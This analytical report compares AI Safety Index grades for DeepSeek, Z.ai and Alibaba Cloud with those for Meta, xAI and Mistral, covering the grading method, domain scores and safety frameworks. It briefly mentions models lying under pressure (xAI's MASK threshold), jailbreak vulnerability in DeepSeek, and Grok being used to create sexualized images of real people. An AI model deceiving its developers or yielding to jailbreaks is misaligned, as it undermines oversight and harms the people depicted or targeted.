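# Chinese AI developers compared with Meta and xAI in safety ratings

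## The companies, the index that grades them and the two explanations

The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave failing overall safety grades to three AI companies: xAI of the United States, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud passed with a D+ or a D-. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the top three places they had held through 2025, but none scored above a C+.

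The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Since November 2024 it has periodically asked outside experts to grade the safety practices of leading AI companies from A to F; the July 2026 edition is the fourth. No Chinese company has come near the top, so the grades can be read as a difference between countries. After the previous edition, in December 2025, The Independent reported that US companies had the best marks and Chinese companies the lowest. This is accurate about the top and bottom of the table but less helpful about the middle, where the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave a D to two American companies (xAI and Meta) and two Chinese ones (Z.ai and DeepSeek). The low Chinese marks may therefore come from something about China, or from ways of working that some Western companies share.

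### The lower group

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the leading three, and the other six companies make up the lower group. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, which anyone could download. Its newer flagship, Muse Spark, is available only through Meta. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the Grok models. Some sources from 2026 use a different name for it. For example, *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), calls the maker of Grok 4.5 "SpaceXAI".

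The three Chinese companies are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Z.ai develops the GLM models in Beijing. The July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) lists it under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's cloud-computing business, develops the Qwen models. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025 with its R1 model and has since released V4. Mistral, a French company that makes the Mistral Large models and the chatbot Le Chat, first appeared in the index in 2026.

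### Frameworks, evaluations, cards and weights

Much of what the institute grades is documents and the testing behind them. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, which results trigger safeguards and who decides. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* is a test of whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A *system card*, or model card, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and safeguards.

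OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how a company's framework, evaluations and system card fit together. OpenAI's framework sets levels of risk, including "High" and "Critical". Its biology evaluations included 350 held-back questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. In the system card, OpenAI says it treats the model as High but below Critical, and describes the safeguards for that level. Outside reviewers never learn of such tests if the company doesn't publish a card, and if it publishes a card but has no framework, they see results with no stated consequence.

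The fourth term, *open weights*, describes how a company releases a model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. If a company releases them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. If it keeps them closed, people can use the model only through the company's own service or a partner's. This matters for safety because further training can remove a model's refusals. When customers train a model on the developer's platform, the developer can keep its filters running. Anyone who has the weights can switch the protections off, unless the developer has built in something that resists tampering, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

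### How the index makes a grade

The institute chose companies for 2026 based on their standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, as of 11 April and on evidence of continued investment in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why it included Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment. DeepSeek released V4 after the institute had settled the list, but in time for reviewers to assess it.

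Next, staff at the institute collect evidence, in this edition up to 3 June 2026. Most of it is public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, blog posts, interviews with company leaders, benchmark results and press reports. An optional 35-question survey adds information that companies do not usually publish, such as their whistleblowing rules. The grades therefore describe particular models as of 3 June. Hiscott and colleagues noted that xAI and Meta had both released newer ones by late July.

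Staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets, each covering one of six domains. Each indicator has its own entry, with a definition, a reason for including it and a summary of the facts for each company.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests that the company has carried out on its flagship model: dangerous-capability evaluations, experiments on how far AI helps people do harm, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
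| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, protection against the removal of safeguards, watermarking, privacy, past incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the published policy identifies risks, sets thresholds, prescribes safeguards and assigns authority |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research meant to keep future, much more capable AI under control |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and how it treats whistleblowers |
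| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure of the model's instructions and intended behavior, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

The sheets go to a panel of seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Reviewers grade only the domains they know. They give each company a letter grade per domain, using a written scale of absolute standards rather than ranking the companies against one another. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score. The overall grade is the average of the domain scores.

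The institute sets no fixed weights for indicators, so each reviewer decides how much a missing bug bounty, for example, should count. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders comparing countries therefore cannot calculate how much a single practice lowered a company's grade. If DeepSeek's open weights lowered its grade for current harms, the published scores do not show by how much. Outsiders have to infer the effect by comparing companies that share the practice but differ in other ways, or companies that differ in the practice but are otherwise similar.

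The averaging also gives every domain equal weight, so the four indicators on safety frameworks count as much toward the overall grade as the ten on information sharing. A company that hasn't published a framework therefore loses heavily for that one omission. Only four of the 37 indicators, all under current harms, are benchmark results from running the model and scoring its behavior. Most of the others depend on what a company has written down, promised or told someone, and one records whether it answered the institute's survey.

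### Two explanations for the low marks

Under the China-specific explanation, the low marks result from Chinese law, institutions or language, or from the way outsiders read them. The Future of Life Institute itself has offered a version of this explanation. In July 2025, when both Chinese companies then in the index failed, the institute cautioned in its press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review*, that the index rewards self-governance and information-sharing, norms it called "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need to govern themselves.

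One explanation for the low grades is that Chinese companies do less on their own initiative because the state does the regulating. If so, the grades describe the companies correctly, though they may understate how much protection the public has. The other explanation is that Chinese companies do roughly what comparable Western companies do, but in forms that graders overlook, such as filings with a regulator or documents in Chinese. In that case, the grades are wrong. Since December 2025, the institute has tried to guard against this second possibility by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules.

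According to the shared-profile explanation, open weights, thin documentation and rapid release lower a company's marks in any country. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral made part of this argument in its own defense, saying that the institute's approach penalizes open-source efforts and that businesses using open models can build in the safety controls they need. Mistral had just come last, so it had an obvious motive to object, but the objection doesn't depend on the company's nationality, and DeepSeek could have made the same one.

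Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, gave the view some early support from the Chinese side. If companies in both countries make similar promises, the promises cannot explain a large gap in grades. This support is limited because promises are a small part of what reviewers look at, and a company can sign a commitment and then do little to keep it.

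The practices affect the grade in different ways. Weight release appears directly in the sheets, under protection against the removal of safeguards. Thin documentation can lower grades in almost every domain, because reviewers mostly read documents. Speed of release has no indicator of its own and can lower a grade only indirectly, for example when a company ships a model before finishing the tests or writing them up.

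If the cause is specific to China, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek should trail Meta and xAI in most of the six domains and score similarly to one another, since they work under the same national laws. The gap should be widest where the index rewards voluntary publication, as with safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies, and narrower on benchmarks, which score a model's answers rather than the company's disclosures. If graders had been misreading Chinese companies, background on Chinese law should also have raised those companies' marks, other things being equal.

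If the companies share a profile, grades should follow their practices regardless of country. A Chinese company that publishes more should do better than one that publishes less, and an American company that stops testing or reporting should get a lower grade. Mistral is the most useful case because it is European, releases open weights and publishes little safety documentation. Its grade should be close to DeepSeek's, as it was in July 2026.

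The institute interprets its result as support for the second explanation, calling inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". Its evidence is that the three failing companies come from three continents, which is rather thin. Europe has only one company in the index, and the two Chinese companies that passed received the lowest passing grade, below Meta's. One failure per continent would also be consistent with Chinese companies facing an extra disadvantage while xAI and Mistral had separate problems. The overall grades can't show which explanation is right, so the companies have to be compared in each domain.

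The two explanations can both be true if one accounts for a company's grade and the other for the practice behind it. Suppose a Chinese company publishes no safety framework because it expects to deal with its regulator in private. The missing framework lowers its grade, just as it would for Mistral, but the company's reason for not publishing one is specific to China. In its notes to reviewers, the institute suggests that different regulatory expectations may partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary commitments. Comparing grades can show whether the same practice earns the same mark in different countries, but it is much weaker evidence of why a company adopted that practice.

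### Poor disclosure or poor practice

The most serious limit of the index, which the institute itself acknowledges, is that companies control what they disclose, so it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The sheet on biological and chemical risk lists "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Perhaps none of them tested for these risks, or perhaps one tested thoroughly and kept the results internal. The reviewers could not find out, and they gave all three an F for risk assessment.

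The institute also cannot verify what companies do report, and it assumes that official statements are true. Together these limits favor companies that publish a lot, because a company may get credit for an exaggerated system card but gets none for good work that nobody writes up. The institute cannot assess some important matters at any company, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, and it concedes that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

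Public evidence can neither confirm nor rule out the claim that the Chinese companies do safety work without disclosing it, and the same claim would defend Mistral and xAI equally well. The grades measure only the safety practices that outsiders can see. When Meta scores above DeepSeek on risk assessment, we can safely conclude that Meta has shown more testing, but the grade doesn't establish whether DeepSeek did less.

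## The grades compared across editions and domains

In early October 2026, the July edition of the AI Safety Index was still the latest. The institute published its last two winter editions in December, and Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced the most recent of them on 2 December 2025, so another may follow before the end of the year. The four existing editions give these overall scores for the lower group, on a scale from 0 to 4.3:

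| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | not graded | 0.33 (F) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | not graded | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |

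In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, came fourth of six companies, contrary to the usual picture of Chinese companies at the bottom. It scored 0.21 less than OpenAI and clearly more than xAI and Meta, and its letter grades equalled or beat those of xAI and Meta in all six domains. Seven months later, its score had fallen by 0.49 and it ranked behind both, while every other company graded in both editions had gained at least 0.2 points.

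If being Chinese carried a fixed penalty, it should have shown up in December 2024 too, especially since reviewers had no summary of Chinese law then. One company in one edition is weak evidence, but the later scores also suggest there is no fixed penalty. Only Meta, xAI and Z.ai have been in the lower group in all four editions, and Z.ai's average over the four (0.93) is close to xAI's (0.95) and only slightly below Meta's (1.03).

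Changes in rank are a poor guide to changes in score. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth between December 2025 and July 2026 although its score fell by 0.11, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further. Meta's rise from sixth to fourth understates its gain of 0.22 points, since only 0.07 points separated those two places in December. An AFP report on the July 2026 edition mistakenly swapped the ranks of Z.ai, which came fifth, and DeepSeek, which came eighth.

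### Group averages

In July 2026 the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. The three leading companies, all American, account for most of that gap. Without them, only Meta and xAI remain on the American side, and the gap is a quarter of a point.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Meta and xAI | 0.70 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.99 |
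| Average of the Chinese companies | 1.11 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
| Lead of Meta and xAI | -0.41 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| The same, without Alibaba Cloud | -0.41 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Western lead with Mistral added | | | | 0.03 |
| The same, without Alibaba Cloud | | | | 0.09 |

Alibaba Cloud joined the index in December 2025, so the later Chinese averages cover a different set of companies from the July 2025 average. Excluding Alibaba changes the gaps only slightly. The December gap shrinks because Alibaba was then the weakest of the three Chinese companies, and the July 2026 gap grows because it was by then nearly the strongest. With or without Alibaba, the large gap of July 2025 had mostly closed by December.

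Adding Mistral to the Western side makes a much bigger difference, cutting the July 2026 lead from 0.25 to 0.03, which is negligible. Mistral is a weak company that was probably included for its location, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the Western average. But DeepSeek was also an exception to the selection rules, and without it the Chinese average rises to 0.88, about 0.11 below Meta and xAI.

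The Western lead in July 2026 also depends entirely on Meta. Without it, xAI and Mistral average 0.49, a quarter of a point below the Chinese companies. With so few companies in each group, adding or removing one can erase or reverse the gap. The range within each group is wider than the gap between them. Meta and xAI are 0.67 apart, and Z.ai and DeepSeek are 0.41 apart.

None of these choices affects the gap between the lower group and the leading three companies. In July 2026, the leading three averaged 2.32 and the six companies in the lower group averaged 0.75. That difference is about six times the gap that separates Meta and xAI from the Chinese companies.

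### The July 2026 grades by domain

Two companies can have similar overall scores for quite different reasons. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in the six domains:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
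| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |

The three Chinese companies trail both Meta and xAI in only two of the six domains, risk assessment and safety frameworks. The China-specific explanation predicts that they would trail both in most domains. Every company in the lower group failed existential safety. The Chinese companies trail Meta in governance and information sharing, but none has a lower governance grade than xAI, and only DeepSeek has a lower information-sharing grade.

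The order reverses in current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. DeepSeek matched Meta and beat xAI. Because this domain includes the benchmark results, the reversal is roughly what one would expect if Chinese companies were safer than their documentation suggests. However, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud's lead over Meta is new. In December 2025, Meta received a D+ in this domain, the same grade as DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud and higher than Z.ai's D.

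The three Chinese companies' grades are less alike than their shared legal environment would suggest. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letter in five domains and almost the same overall score, but DeepSeek's grades are closer to Mistral's. DeepSeek and Mistral also share a letter in five domains, differing only in current harms, and their overall scores are 0.14 apart, compared with 0.41 for DeepSeek and Z.ai. Mistral, a European company with no published framework and little testing to show, failed both domains where the Chinese companies trail Meta and xAI, so low grades in those domains are not unique to Chinese companies. It did no better than DeepSeek in either domain, and it did worse than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in frameworks.

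### What a letter covers

Half of the lower group's 36 domain grades are Fs, and an F can represent quite different scores. The published scores imply that the Future of Life Institute rounds down when an average falls between two letter grades. xAI received an F for an average of 0.65, although that is much closer to 0.7, the value of a D-, than to 0. All 30 overall grades in the four editions are consistent with rounding down. The only conflicting evidence is a sentence in the institute's July 2026 report that calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+, which would be correct if the institute rounded to the nearest letter. The tables in the same report give OpenAI a C, as does Axios.

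The domain grades must follow the same rule, or something close to it. If the institute had rounded each domain score to the nearest letter, Meta's overall score could be at most about 1.26 given its six domain grades, but the published score is 1.32. Z.ai's overall score is also too high for that kind of rounding.

An F therefore covers averages from 0 to just under 0.7, while the other letters in the lower group's range each cover only 0.3 or 0.4 points. If two of four reviewers give a company a D+ in a domain and the other two give it an F, the average is 0.65 and the table shows an F, the same as if all four had given it an F.

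At least one reviewer probably gave Z.ai a passing grade in a domain that the table marks F. Z.ai's six letter grades, each counted at its lowest possible value, average 0.57, against 0.68 for Alibaba Cloud, yet Z.ai's published score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's. Z.ai's C-, D- and D can account for only about half of the gap between its minimum average and its published score. The rest must come from the domains marked F, where Z.ai averaged at least 0.3. By the same arithmetic, Mistral's and DeepSeek's Fs cannot all be zeros either.

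Near a grade boundary, a small change in score can change the letter grade. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. In December 2025, DeepSeek got a D and Alibaba Cloud a D- with scores 0.04 apart, while xAI and DeepSeek both got a D with scores 0.15 apart. Three companies got an F in July 2026, including xAI and Mistral, but xAI's score was closer to that of Alibaba Cloud, which passed, than to Mistral's.

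### Meta and xAI against Z.ai

Of the three Chinese companies, Z.ai is the most useful for a direct comparison because it has the longest record and the highest score. The next table breaks down the difference between its scores and those of Meta and xAI in July 2026. The figures are approximate because each letter grade is counted at its lowest value. A plus sign means the American company scored higher.

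| Domain | Meta minus Z.ai | xAI minus Z.ai | Average of Meta and xAI minus Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.00 |
| Current harms | -1.0 | -1.7 | -1.02 |
| Safety frameworks | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.88 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | +1.3 | 0 | +0.42 |
| Information sharing | +0.3 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average over six domains | +0.48 | -0.12 | +0.26 |
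| Difference in published scores | +0.44 | -0.23 | +0.25 |

Meta's lead over Z.ai comes mainly from risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Even allowing for rounding in the letter grades, Meta was at least 0.6 points ahead in risk assessment and governance and at least 0.7 ahead in frameworks, while Z.ai was at least 0.7 ahead in current harms. If Z.ai had matched Meta in risk assessment and frameworks alone, it would have gained about 0.38 points overall, nearly all of Meta's lead.

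Z.ai scores higher overall than xAI because of one domain, current harms. xAI failed that domain, where reviewers criticized the use of Grok to make sexualized images of real people. In the other five domains, xAI has a higher letter grade in two and the same grade in three. The gap in current harms is between 1.0 and 2.0 points, which accounts for 0.17 to 0.33 points in the overall score, and Z.ai's published overall lead is 0.23. Without current harms, the two companies would be about level, with xAI averaging between 0.63 and 0.79 and Z.ai between 0.65 and 0.72.

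Z.ai trails one American company mostly because of missing tests, policies and governance arrangements, and leads another because of that company's record of harm. Neither result appears to reflect a difference between countries. The current harms domain helps the Chinese companies in the comparison. Excluding it for every company widens the lead of Meta and xAI over them from 0.25 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who thinks of safety mainly as testing and planning for severe risks would therefore find the Chinese companies further behind than they are in the overall scores.

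With Mistral included, the Western side leads by only about 0.1 to 0.3, even in this narrower comparison. Mistral's five-domain average is 0.25 to 0.4, close to DeepSeek's average of about 0.4.

### Why small changes between editions mean little

The Future of Life Institute has kept the same six domains and grading scale in every edition but has changed almost everything else at least once. The first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The institute counted 33 in July 2025, 35 in December 2025 and 37 in July 2026.

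Some of these changes could affect the comparison between countries. In December 2025 the institute dropped two security tests because it could not repeat them on newer models. One, by the technology company Cisco, measured how easily automated attacks could get around a model's refusals. Five months earlier the institute had told DeepSeek to fix an "extreme jailbreak vulnerability", so dropping that test may have helped DeepSeek, although the benchmark collection that replaced it also covers jailbreaks. The December edition also moved lobbying from governance to information sharing and added three indicators on international commitments and statements. In July 2026 the institute added safety incidents and military use to current harms. At the same time, Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D- and Z.ai's rose from D to C-. Outsiders can't tell how much of these grade changes came from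 the models and how much from the new indicators.

The panel changed as well. Six reviewers graded the companies in July 2025. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined in December, bringing the panel to eight. By July 2026, two reviewers had left and Robert Trager had joined, leaving seven. Even with a written scale, reviewers must judge what counts as a D, and new reviewers may judge differently. The risk assessment grades give some reason to think that the July 2026 panel was stricter. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, six received a lower letter in that domain, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from B to C+. All three Chinese companies dropped to an F from a D or D+. Part of their fall may therefore reflect stricter grading, which would have been especially visible in their case because they were already near the bottom of the scale.

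The models reviewed also differ between editions. The Future of Life Institute graded DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and xAI's Grok 4 in December 2025. The July 2025 scores predate Grok 4, and by July 2026 DeepSeek had V4. A company can lose points for testing its new model less than its old one, even if its policies have not changed.

These changes often came together, so their effects are hard to separate. The notes on Chinese law, which reviewers first had in December 2025, explain at most part of the movement in grades. In that edition Z.ai gained 0.50 points and DeepSeek 0.65, while Meta and xAI barely moved, which suggests that reviewers may have misread the Chinese companies before. But the panel and the indicators changed in the same edition, and Google DeepMind, which the notes did not cover, gained 0.32. In July 2026 reviewers still had the notes, but Z.ai lost about half of its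 gain and DeepSeek lost most of its own.

Even within one edition, a few reviewers' choices can change a company's overall score by a tenth of a point. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, giving each company 24 grades. Changing four of those grades from F to D- would raise the overall score by 0.12. Moving from F to D- adds 0.7 to a reviewer's grade, about twice as much as any other single step, so disagreements over whether a company barely passes have an outsized effect on the scores of companies in the lower group. On the same assumption, xAI would have passed in July 2026 if two reviewers had given it a D- instead of an F in one domain. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

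Between consecutive editions, a lower-group company's score has moved by an average of 0.36 points, which is more than Meta and xAI's lead over the Chinese companies in either of the last two editions. In the latest edition, DeepSeek's and xAI's scores fell the most, by 0.55 and 0.52 points respectively.

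## Published safety frameworks

The three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, trailed Meta and xAI on safety frameworks in July 2026, mainly because none of them had published one by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Mistral had not published one either, while Meta, xAI and the leading three companies each had. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve published frameworks by the research organization METR, covers Meta and xAI but not Mistral or any Chinese developer.

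The Future of Life Institute's four indicators for this domain are risk identification, risk analysis (which includes the thresholds), risk treatment (the safeguards) and risk governance. It took them from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. A framework is supposed to require the company to apply a particular safeguard or stop when a model's result passes a threshold. If the framework attaches no consequence to a threshold, the company can cross it without breaking its own rules.

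### What Meta and xAI have published

Meta's current framework is version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026. xAI has issued three versions of its framework since August 2025. The index graded the oldest, the Risk Management Framework (xAI, 2025), although xAI had updated it on 30 December (xAI, 2025), five months before the institute's deadline. The third version took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026), four weeks after the deadline.

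| | Meta, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Malicious use (mainly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks), loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Threshold | "High" risk if releasing the model could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | The risk must be "acceptable"; no figures |
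| If a model crosses it | Meta holds the model until it has put safeguards in place and validated them | The model fails the test for release, but xAI may decide that the benefits outweigh the risk | xAI does not proceed |
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer, supported by a Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and holds workshops with experts to find a chain of events that could lead to each one. It then works out which AI capabilities the chain would need and designs tests for them. The index's reviewers credited this as "strong threat modeling" but complained that Meta "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". A risk qualifies only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreversible.

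xAI's December version was detailed on biological and chemical weapons and thin on everything else. xAI worked with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, to identify five steps that its models should not help with: planning an attack, getting around supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and carrying out the laboratory work. Filters watch conversations for those topics. For cyberattacks xAI had no such list and relied on its models' ordinary refusals, because outside tests had rated them below a human professional. Six months later xAI wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it added filters and monitoring to the refusals.

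### Thresholds and their consequences

The December version contains the most concrete thresholds that either company has published. xAI and SecureBio wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and xAI would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones. This measures how well the model's refusals work, not how much dangerous knowledge it has. xAI also named four tests of dangerous capability, covering virology, hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols and hacking, but set no pass mark for any of them.

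xAI's other figure concerns honesty. The MASK benchmark compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. It is difficult to see how a limit this loose could give early warning of a model that deceives its developers, which is the risk xAI lists it under.

Neither figure is binding, because xAI says in the same document that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example is a model with strong hacking skills that is released only to trusted defenders. That seems reasonable, but xAI does not limit the exception to such cases or name anyone who can grant it. The index's reviewers made the same objection to the August version, calling its thresholds "effectively non-binding". They found no defined decision-maker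 and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

The institute's use of an outdated version probably did xAI little harm. The December text mentions periodic audits, which the institute had not found in the August one. But xAI assigns them to its "risk owners", who are also responsible for reducing the risks, so the audits are not independent. The December text also lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths to the California legal standard of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Both versions alternatively accept a billion dollars of damage. Neither change connects a test result to a release decision.

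The June 2026 version partly makes that connection. xAI now says it will develop or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for safety, and it has removed the passage about benefits outweighing risks. This promise is stricter than the old one but harder to check, because xAI has also removed both figures and refers to "risk tiers" without setting them out. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a given release broke the rule.

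Meta's thresholds have a similar weakness. Meta rates each model's risk as moderate or lower, high, or critical. For cyberattacks, a model that falls short on simpler hacking exercises counts as moderate or lower, and one that does well moves on to harder ones. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta promises automated tests, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous answers, and studies with people, but the institute says it has published no pass marks. The reviewers considered this part inadequate.

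Meta is much clearer about the procedure. The two named officers assign the model a risk level before safeguards, which determines the security measures Meta must apply before it can consider a release. Meta then assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and the Chief AI Officer approves the model, asks for more tests or requires further safeguards. The same officer oversees the whole evaluation process, no auditor checks it, and Meta has not said whether its board can block a release. Independent oversight is therefore weak, but someone is accountable for the decision. That accountability and the threat modeling probably explain most of the gap between Meta's C- and xAI's D.

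### Weaker promises to pause

A framework offers the most protection if it commits a company to stop when it cannot make a model safe. In version 1.1 of its framework, from July 2025, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical level and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The corresponding sentence in version 2 omits those words and refers to a table of measures instead. The new wording alone would be weak evidence that Meta had retreated from its commitment to pause, but the institute also concluded that it had.

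The same revision made Meta's thresholds more sensitive. Version 1.1 assessed how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, while version 2 requires only that the model contribute substantially to one, a test that more models will meet. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), describes the update as "more rigorous" and cites the new section on loss of control and new public reports on each model's risks. It doesn't mention the promise to stop. The framework now applies to more models but may require less of Meta when a model reaches the highest level.

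The three leading companies have all moved toward weaker commitments. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause on its own if necessary, but now promises only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to other companies' releases if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise and its safeguards remain stronger than theirs. In the institute's view, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped its earlier commitment. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

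These retreats make the gap between companies with and without frameworks smaller in practice than it appears from the published documents. A gap remained in the grades because reviewers also gave the leading three credit for detailed risk categories, procedures and named responsibilities.

### The Seoul commitments

Some of the companies without a framework had promised to write one. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, Meta, xAI and Mistral all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Each framework was to define the level of risk the company considered intolerable, explain what the company would do if a model reached it, and assign responsibility inside the company. Signatories also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

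Meta has delivered most of what it promised, although some of its thresholds remain vague and it has weakened its commitment to stop. xAI has published a document with only part of the promised content. In the version the index graded, xAI did not explain what would happen after a failed test or who would decide. Z.ai and Mistral had published nothing by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign in Seoul, so they broke no promise there.

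China's Z.ai and France's Mistral failed to keep a commitment that two American companies, Meta and xAI, kept at least in part. On paper, Z.ai and Mistral must still halt a model whose risks they cannot control, which is arguably a firmer pledge than Meta's current one. But neither has set the level of risk that would require it to halt, so the pledge has no practical effect.

### Grades without a framework

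Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- for safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Reviewers gave all four some credit for signing general commitments, though one dismissed the commitments as generic. The three Chinese companies had signed the Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments, which come from a research institute under China's industry ministry. Signatories agree to appoint a leader for AI safety, set up specialized teams, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and assess how people could abuse AI in high-risk fields. The Future of Life Institute found nothing in the document about turning those baselines into measurable thresholds.

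DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all signed the same document, but only DeepSeek failed. The institute gave the other two extra credit for their dedicated safety teams. Z.ai reported in the institute's survey that it had a Safety Center with at least ten technical employees. They work on immediate product safety, such as blocking jailbreaks, rather than the catastrophic risks that a framework is supposed to address. Alibaba Cloud splits its safety work between the Qwen developers and Alibaba's security team. The institute lists no comparable team at DeepSeek or Mistral, but neither company answered the survey, so either may have a team that reviewers did not know about.

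xAI's framework earned it very little by comparison. Its D is one step above the D- that Z.ai received with no framework at all. Allowing for the way the institute rounds grades, the two companies were less than 0.6 points apart in this domain, which makes a difference of less than 0.1 in the overall score. Meta's C- put it between 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead of Z.ai, worth 0.12 to 0.22 overall. A missing framework is costly next to a good one but hardly matters next to a weak one. If Z.ai published something like xAI's August 2025 document, its overall grade would probably still be a D-.

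Mistral did no better in this domain than any of the Chinese companies, so the grades show no sign of a penalty for being Chinese. Nationality may still be related to whether a company publishes a framework, since two of the three Western companies in the lower group have one and none of the three Chinese companies does. Part of the reason may be that California now requires large developers to publish a framework, although Meta and xAI had both done so before the state passed its law.

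### How other ratings treat the same companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks using the same four parts as the index. Its 65 weighted criteria were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Meta received 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

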